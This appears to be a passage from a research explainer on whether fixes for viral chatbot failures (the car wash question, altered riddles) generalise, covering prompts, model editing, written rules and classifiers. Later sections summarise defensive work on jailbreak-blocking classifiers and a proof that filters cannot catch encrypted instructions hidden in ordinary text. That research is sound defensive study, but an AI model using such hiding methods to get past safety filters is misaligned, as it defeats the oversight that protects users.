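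Two weeks later Jo found that InterviewMate was answering "walk", even though its system prompt contained the same method. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the short prompt with the role and the method produced the correct answer in all 100 runs on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, the same method produced the correct answer in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

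Jo blames other lines in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. This reply illustrates the proposed cause well, but it is only one example, and Jo did not rerun the test without the suspect lines. The long prompt also included an instruction to play a candidate in a job interview, which could have affected the model's answers in other ways.

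The experiments cover one question and one family of models, and they don't include a case where walking is right, so the short prompt's perfect score could reflect a bias towards driving. The results still matter for stopgap instructions because the system prompts of commercial chatbots are long and change often. A line that suppresses a fault when a developer first tests it may stop working after someone adds an unrelated line about style.

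### Knowledge that models have but don't use

The models in these tests surely knew that a car wash needs a car. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 told Jo to walk, Jo asked how the car would get washed. With no system prompt, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo's question was leading, but it could hardly have worked if the model didn't already know this.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil as stated. In one, somebody wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. The requests contain many prices, distances and times that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. A model passes only if it points out the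 problem and doesn't carry out the calculation or plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight scored below 30%. Scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures in a request increased.

These scores are a poor guide to how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests for their difficulty. They tested each candidate request on one of four strong models. If the model noticed the hidden problem, they had the request rewritten to hide it better, and they kept only versions that had caused a failure. These four models, which included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were among the 12 in the final test, so the selection probably lowered their scores more than those of the others.

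Many of the failures occurred even though the model had identified the problem. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, identified it early but still carried out the request in 44% of all cases. The researchers took such answers from four models and asked the models only whether the underlying claim was true, without the task. The models then gave a sound answer in 90% to 97% of cases.

Wu and colleagues conclude from this that the models have the knowledge but the task suppresses it. This is convincing for the answers they rechecked, but in all of those the model had already noticed the problem. They did not recheck the answers in which a model never mentioned the problem, which made up 31% of Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of some other models'. The models probably knew the facts in most of these cases too, since the facts are so simple.

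Telling the models to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable raised GLM-5.1's score from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that called all requests impossible would get a perfect score. The test therefore cannot show whether the instruction also made the models reject sensible requests, which is a serious gap given the CORE-100 results.

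Teaching a model that a car must be present at a car wash fixes little if the model already knows that. The developer has to train the model to check what a goal requires before it answers. That is harder than teaching a single fact, but it would help with far more questions.

### Famous answers to changed riddles

A model can also fail by repeating a memorized answer to a riddle that has been changed. In the classic version of one riddle, a boy is hurt in a crash that kills his father, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle to say the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that repeats the usual answer will still say "his mother".

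In another old puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a version in which the boat has three secure compartments. The farmer can load all three and cross once, but a model that follows the familiar solution will send him back and forth. Anthropic once instructed Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle to prevent this kind of mistake.

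*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 riddles from the internet and an altered version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days explains it. The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, and had 100 people answer six questions each.

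| | Original riddles | Altered twins |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered twins came from finding clever tricks where there were none. People more often took a real riddle too literally. All nine models did worse on the twins. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that dropped most, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped least.

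None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the results are probably worse than users of a reasoning model would see. In a 2025 test of trivial versions of well-known puzzles, Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than the others. They also reworded 64 of the trivial versions to remove their resemblance to the originals. Every model improved, which shows that the models could do the reasoning and that the resemblance was part of the problem.

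Smaller models have more trouble. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, keeping the structure but changing the answer. The best of five small open models, a version of Qwen 2.5, gave 74 correct answers, and Mistral 7B gave 33. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would do much better, but the 2026 models that Fascendini's team tested still made the error.

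### How training on a viral riddle could backfire

Suppose a developer adds the car wash question and the answer "drive" to a model's training data. Training adjusts the weights to make "drive" more likely after that text, but the example doesn't show which part of the text matters. The model could learn to check where the car needs to be, or it could learn that questions mentioning a car wash call for "drive", or that a choice between walking and driving is usually a trick. All three would produce the right answer in training.

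| Question | Right answer | Model that checks where the car must be | Model that links "car wash" with "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the car, 50 metres away | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Wash the car, other wording and distance | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Buy a gift card at the car wash | Walk | Walk | Drive |
| Have new tyres fitted across the street | Drive | Drive | Probably walk, as before |

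The last two rows show separate faults. The fix is too narrow to cover the tyre question. It also applies to the gift card question when it shouldn't, producing a wrong answer where the earlier one may have been right.

Fascendini and colleagues found evidence of something similar with old riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 means no relation) and the less likely it was to solve the altered twin (0.76). This is a correlation, and riddles that are common online may also be the ones whose twins are hardest to recognise as changed. To test for causation, an experiment would have to train copies of one model on some riddles and not on others, then test both on the twins.

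The remedy is to train on pairs of similar questions with different answers. If the data contain both the original question and the gift card question, whose answer is "walk", a model that only links "car wash" with "drive" will get one of them wrong, and training will push it towards a rule that fits both. Adding questions about tyre shops and petrol stations would make the fix more general, but all this takes more work than adding one famous question.

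### Whether developers trained on the question

Outsiders can't tell whether any developer did this, because the companies behind the main commercial models don't publish their training data. As with the strawberry question, a newer model may also have learned the answer from web pages about the joke, or it may reason better. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that ChatGPT had got the question right, but the announcement didn't settle which explanation was correct.

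Some experts are more certain. IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, who says the question no longer works because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned". She doesn't say which models learned it or how she knows, and her claim is too sweeping. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll from its newer service for comparing models, 36 of 49 models still recommended walking. In a smaller Opper poll, 22 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. Such polls may include many older models whose weights no longer change, so they don't rule out that newer ones have learned the answer.

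A model can also get the answer through web search, without training. When Opper put a similar question to Sonar Pro, which searches the web, the model correctly chose to take the car and cited pages about the "AI car wash test". In February it had argued from calories and answered correctly in only four of ten runs. Perplexity didn't have to change anything, because the viral failure had led people to publish web pages explaining the right answer. The benefit would be narrow, because a search for a less famous errand would find no such explanation.

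More reasoning is another possible cause. Chris Hay, also of IBM, told IBM Think that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" mode switched off. That fits the riddle results of Malek's team, but it can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors on the car wash type in CORE-100 and still applied many requirements that weren't there. Li and colleagues did not vary how long the models could reason, so how much extra reasoning would improve selectivity is unknown.

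There seem to be no published car wash results for models released since September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The newest model with a published answer appears to be Claude Opus 4.8, which chose driving in the single run shown in Opper's *I want to wash my car*. The latest models would very probably answer the original question correctly, since several models did so every time in February. A more informative test would ask them about the gift card, the tyre shop and new, unpublished errands, and put the same questions to the February models still available through APIs. If a developer's newer model always got the car wash question right but had hardly improved on the tyre shop question, the most likely explanation would be training on the famous question.

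## Laboratory tests of how far a fix spreads

Researchers who control a model's weights can correct one answer, then count how many variants of the question the correction also fixes and measure how much else it changes. Unlike outsiders testing a commercial chatbot, they know what was changed and can measure success rates before and after the correction.

### Rewriting one fact in the weights

*Model editing* changes a small part of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual procedure with an edit that changes the model's answer about the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English.

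A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers called a hidden state represents each token, and the layer's weights turn it into a new list. The editors first look for the point where changing the hidden state most affects the answer. This is often the last token of the subject's name, here "Darrieux", at a particular layer. If *k* is the state that enters the layer and *W* is the layer's weights, the output is *Wk*.

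Next, the editors search for a different output, *m*, that would make the model complete the sentence with "English". They leave the weights alone at this stage and adjust *m* in small steps until the answer changes. Finally, they calculate a change to the weights, Δ, that produces this output whenever *k* comes in:

(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *m*

They also try to keep the outputs for a sample of unrelated text about the same.

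In the simplest version of this calculation, the edit shifts the output for any other state *k*′ by

(*m* − *Wk*) × (*k* · *k*′) / (*k* · *k*)

The fraction measures how much the two states overlap, so a state with an overlap of 0.9 gets 90% of the shift and one with no overlap gets none. A reworded question about Darrieux's mother tongue should produce nearly the same state at her name, so it should get the new answer too. But a question about her birthplace may also produce a similar state, even though its answer should stay the same.

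After editing a fact in a model, researchers normally ask about it directly, ask again in other words, and ask about unrelated facts to see whether the edit made those answers worse. Two common editing methods are ROME, which changes one fact at a time, and MEMIT, which can change many at once.

### Consequences that should change too

A model can pass all three tests and still contradict the new fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of updating a model that still lists the footballer Lionel Messi as a Paris Saint-Germain player after his move to Inter Miami.

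| Question | Before the edit | Right answer after the edit | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team does Messi play for? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami | The edited question |
| What is the name of Messi's club? | Paris Saint-Germain | Inter Miami | A paraphrase |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Shakespeare | Shakespeare | An unrelated fact |
| Which league does Messi's team play in? | Ligue 1 | Major League Soccer | A consequence |

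The last answer depends on two facts. The edit supplies Messi's new team, and the model may already have learned which league Inter Miami plays in. But edited models often fail to combine these facts, and may still name the French league. Cohen and colleagues call the changes that an edit implies for other facts *ripple effects*.

"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models ranging from GPT-2 to LLaMA. It counted only successful edits and test questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, the methods' average accuracy was only 38% to 66%. Edits carried over well to other names for the same person, but much less reliably to facts that followed logically from the edit. When ROME was used on GPT-J, accuracy on these logical consequences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and under 6% for popular ones, which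 tend to have many more related facts.

In samples of 200 failures per model and method, the model kept its original answer in at most 32%. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. A tester who checks only whether the embarrassing old answer is gone will therefore overestimate how well the fix worked.

The best method Cohen and colleagues tested was to put the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. On LLaMA, this beat ROME, which edits the weights, by an average of 29 percentage points. A stopgap instruction in a system prompt works the same way, so its effect can reach further than that of a change to the weights.

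### Why the early scores were too high

These results date from 2023, when papers on model editing commonly reported success rates near 100% on the edited question itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success came from lenient marking. They collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions, edited a model to correct the ones it had got wrong, and then let it answer freely. For Llama 2, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

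Earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word, asked it only for the next word each time, and stopped it once the answer reached the right length. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The old procedure would have cut this off after "April 1st" and marked it correct. In one comparison, letting the model finish its answer lowered ROME's score from 95% to 48%.

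The table shows results for three methods on Llama 3. Unlike the other two, GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged. It stores each correction in a separate memory and applies it when a prompt closely matches the one stored with it.

| Method | Edited question, old marking | Paraphrase, old marking | Edited question, free answer | Paraphrase, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 98.8% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
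| ROME | 98.7% | 86.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 36.6% | 1.8% | 10.3% |

GRACE is about the closest laboratory method to a hard-coded answer. Under the old marking, it had a variant gap of 63 points, compared with 12 for ROME and 1 for fine-tuning. It did even worse in the realistic test, partly because that test placed a general instruction before each question, so the text no longer matched the stored prompt. *CRANE* (2026) reports the same weakness in a model that also accepts images: a different photograph of the same subject bypassed GRACE's memory completely. Fine-tuned corrections still worked in 78% to 97% of cases across the reworded questions and new photographs.

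Developers also have to correct more than one mistake. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 corrections one after another, average success fell to about 9%, and the models kept only about a fifth of the unrelated knowledge tested. The fine-tuning method did best, at about 40%. An editing method that looks harmless when used once can therefore be useless for routine product repairs.

### Edits that attach to a name

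The overlap formula suggests that an edit may link the new answer to the subject's name, whatever the question. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured this by asking edited models about a different property of the same subject. With MEMIT on Llama 3.1, the model ranked the new answer above the right one in 73% of cases, up from 2% before the edit. An edit to Messi's team could therefore be both too broad, by spoiling an answer about his birthplace, and too narrow, by failing to update his league.

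Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with the word "not". After they used MEMIT to teach Llama 3 a set of facts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", the model gave the new answer 98% of the time, but it also gave that answer 69% of the time when the prompt ended in "is not". When they taught it negative statements, such as that her mother language is *not* English, the model completed the positive versions with the negated word, such as "English", 82% of the time.

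In one of Liu and colleagues' four datasets, Llama 3 gave the new answer to negated prompts in only 4% to 8% of cases, so their conclusion that all nine methods fail completely on negation in every dataset is too strong. Their other test is more convincing. After MEMIT's edits, Qwen 2.5 could complete 93% of the edited statements in the dataset that includes Darrieux, but it judged only 37% of them correctly when asked whether they were true or false. The edits had changed what the model wrote after a particular phrase, but often did not enable it to use the same fact to answer a true-or-false question.

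### Why step-by-step answers help

More recent results are better, at least when people use an edited model as a chatbot. Ye and colleagues asked edited models about the consequences of their edits in the ordinary chat format and let them answer at length. Another model marked the answers, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 65.8 after edits with ROME, compared with 6.4 before. Most answers after the edits scored at one extreme or the other, with 57% getting full marks and 24% getting none.

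The edited model wrote out the steps in about four fifths of its correct answers. MEMIT's score also rose with the models' general ability, from 47 for the weakest to about 61 for Qwen3.5-9B. This comparison covers only four models from different families, but Cohen and colleagues had also found that ROME's edits spread better in larger models.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, required models to answer immediately and got a more discouraging result. In one illustration, a model is trained on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model states this correctly, but when asked for her country's head of state, it still names the one from her old country. Across three open models, the models recalled fine-tuned facts correctly at least 97% of the time when asked directly, but correctly answered only about 30% of questions that needed a second step.

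Before the edit, the models scored only 51% to 54% on the same chains of facts. Compared with that baseline, the 30% score means that editing removed almost half of an already limited ability.

Shi traced the loss to where training stores the correction. To find a country's head of state, the model uses its internal representation of the country in the middle layers. Fine-tuning mainly changes later layers, where the model prepares the next word. The model then writes "Japan" correctly, but its middle layers still represent the old country. The step from country to head of state already worked. When Shi inserted the representation that the model forms on reading "Japan", success on a fill-in version of the questions rose from about a quarter to more than half in one model.

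This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When a model first writes "She is a citizen of Japan", that sentence becomes part of its input, and the country enters the early layers as ordinary text. This can't happen if the model has to answer at once. A correction could therefore seem narrow in a quick voice assistant but general in a product that reasons before it answers, even if both use the same weights.

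Shi also developed a training method that makes the phrase "her country" produce the same internal state as "Japan", while leaving the states for other people's countries unchanged. It raised success on the two-step questions to between 62% and 71%, and did less damage to related facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact, such as one person's citizenship, Qwen 2.5 kept only 42% of its correct answers about the same property of other subjects. With the new method it kept 66%, so correcting a single fact still caused a large loss.

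Not every recent test shows progress. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, 2026) found that ROME and fine-tuning still handled the logical consequences of an edit poorly, though it tested them on models older than Llama and Mistral.

### Corrections written as rules

A developer can write down when a model goes wrong and what it should do then, instead of changing a fact in the model. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, tried this on a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program misread slang, so they gave it rules such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

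Their system handles the two halves of a rule separately. One component, the gate, estimates the probability *g* that the condition applies to the review. Another predicts the label with the rule's information added. The final prediction is a mixture:

*g* × (prediction with the rule) + (1 − *g*) × (original prediction)

As an invented example, suppose the original program gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 20% chance of being positive, and the rule raises this to 95%. If the gate assigns a 90% probability that the rule applies, the final probability is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. For a review about police finding a bomb in the restaurant, the gate's value should be close to zero, leaving the original prediction almost unchanged.

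Murty and colleagues tested both situations, using reviews that contained slang and a smaller set of 67 sentences in which the same words had their usual meaning.

| Repair | Correct on slang | Correct on the usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 100% |
| Search-and-replace rules | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Written rule placed before the review | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Written rule with a gate | 93.2% | 100% |

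Search and replace fixed some slang, but it also broke sentences that had been fine, which a measure of selectivity would show. Without the last column, it would look like an easy and fairly good repair.

The gate was not always reliable. On a different task, deciding from a text whether two people are married, six of seven rules lowered the score when used alone, because the gate applied them to texts they didn't fit. With all seven available, the system usually picked the most suitable rule, and the score rose from 65.5 to 72.9 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. The researchers also had to train the system in advance on the general kinds of rule that people might write. They expected it to do poorly on an entirely new kind, such as one that requires counting.

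Developers no longer need a special gate to use written rules, because current chatbots can follow instructions in plain language. Models from 2022 did this badly (third row of the table). OpenAI's instruction about goblins is a conditional rule, with an exception for cases where creatures are relevant. But the model now has to decide whether the condition applies, and it can get this wrong, as the car wash experiments showed.

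### From a few failures to many

The usual alternative to a rule is training the model on corrected examples. The number needed depends on the fault and on which variants the tester tries. Murty and colleagues trained their review classifier on between 2 and 128 labelled examples to see how many it needed to match the written rules. Matching one rule about star ratings took more than 100 examples, as did matching the seven rules about marriage.

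For slang, 16 examples were enough, but accuracy on the usual meanings fell as the researchers added more, probably because the classifier learned to associate "bomb" and similar words with a particular verdict. The extra examples were real, correctly labelled reviews, but they included too few cases in which relying on those words gives the wrong label.

The variety of training examples can matter more than their number. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how a developer could defend a chatbot after seeing just one successful example of each of several jailbreak types. They had a language model write up to 1,000 variants for each type. They then used these variants and harmless requests to train a classifier that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot.

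The classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, which the researchers had kept out of training, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but this test was easier because the requests came from the same collection as the harmless training examples.

One comparison in the study isolates the effect of variety. The researchers trained the classifier without the variants, repeating the original examples until the training set was just as large. Attacks then succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. The classifier learned much less about what the attacks had in common from repeated examples than from varied ones.

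Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that block matching prompts, a more elaborate form of the forbidden-word list. The patterns did nearly as well against new attacks of the known types but clearly worse against altered ones, as one would expect of a filter that depends on wording.

The result is encouraging for developers because the expansion is automatic and starts from a single reported failure. It is a limited guide to repairing riddles or letter counting, though, because the classifier only has to recognise and block a type of prompt, while a chatbot has to recognise a car wash question and also answer it correctly. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers who knew about the defence might find ways around it.

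More varied training text doesn't help if it varies in the wrong way. Shi tested CaKE, a method in which a language model writes extra practice questions about each new fact. It improved overall scores, but did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on two-step questions whose answer was never part of the inserted fact. The practice questions had given the model more ways to state the new fact without making it easier to use. In Conde's experiment, training a model to count r's likewise did little to improve how well it counted a's.

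### What a separate filter cannot detect

Despite the jailbreak classifier's success, there are limits to how good such a filter can become, as Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof concerns a filter that inspects prompts before an untrusted model receives them. The filter's makers can try prompts on the model while training the filter, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's internal workings. It must let through nearly all innocent prompts and run much faster than the model. The speed condition is reasonable because if the filter were as capable as the model, people could use the filter instead.

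The proof also assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve in less than a fixed amount of computing time. Under these assumptions, there are models for which no such filter can tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones. The sender hides an encrypted instruction in the word choices of an ordinary-looking text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover the instruction, but the filter doesn't.

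A related result shows that an output filter can fail to distinguish harmful answers from safe ones even if it has more computing power than the model, because it can be too hard to work out whether an answer is harmful. Letting the filter rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them doesn't solve this if the hidden message can survive the changes.

These results concern what can exist. The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for hidden instructions and obey them, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone against skilled attackers, especially if nobody can inspect the model.

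But the limits that Ball and colleagues prove don't explain why the filter that blocked "David Mayer" blocked too much. Their proof assumes a sender who works hard to get a message past the filter, and an ordinary user who types a blocked name is hiding nothing. Finding a name in a text also takes very little computation.

For everyday errors, a filter's main limit is simpler: it can only stop answers that it can identify as wrong. A short program can easily check a letter count. To catch an invented crime, the filter would need reliable facts about the person, and to catch bad advice about a car wash, it would need to infer that the car has to be there. Building either of these filters would mean building most of what the chatbot itself was missing.

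### Features that predict a wide reach

How far a correction spreads seems to depend more on what triggers it than on which part of the product contains it. GRACE's memory and a list of blocked names both depend on close matches to known text, and both miss variants. Peng's classifier also sits outside the model, but it learned what many differently worded prompts had in common and generalized far beyond the original examples. Changing the model's weights does not guarantee a general fix, as the Japanese citizenship example shows.

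A developer's choice of training examples is therefore a useful clue to how far a fix will spread, though outsiders rarely learn about it. Twenty rewordings of the strawberry question would probably fix that question thoroughly. Examples with different words and letters would be a better sign of a broad fix, and so would examples in which the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer. Murty and colleagues prevented one such shortcut while training their system to follow rules. They replaced key words with nonsense such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the system could not memorise the meaning and had to read the rule each time. Without these replacements, accuracy on a set of tests that depended on the rules fell from 71% to 56%.

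Corrections also spread further when the model can reason with them in writing. This favours putting facts and rules in the prompt and letting the model think before it answers, but the developer pays for the extra text and computing time with every answer.

### From open models to commercial chatbots

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, and many used models now several years old. The leading commercial models are far more capable and usually reason at length. Since edits spread better in stronger models and in longer answers, the low scores from 2023 almost certainly understate how well a current chatbot could use a corrected fact.

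Many laboratory edits are also unusually hard for a model to absorb because they insert falsehoods, such as that a French actress's mother tongue is English, which contradict everything else the model has learned about the subject. When a company corrects a real mistake, the rest of the training data normally supports the correction. Yang and colleagues corrected real errors and still got poor results, so the use of falsehoods cannot fully explain why laboratory edits perform poorly.

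The results on editing individual facts may have little bearing on commercial practice. In their accounts of viral failures, the companies mention prompts, filters, reward signals and new training data, but never rewriting single facts. Most of the failures also did not involve isolated facts. A model that miscounts letters or fails to account for the need to bring the car needs a better procedure, and there is no single fact to rewrite.

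The findings about filters should apply more directly to commercial chatbots, because commercial filters are often small, separate models like the one Peng and colleagues trained. One of the three chatbots they protected ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lesson about shortcuts probably applies too, but nobody outside the companies can test this by training copies of their models on one viral riddle and measuring what else changes.
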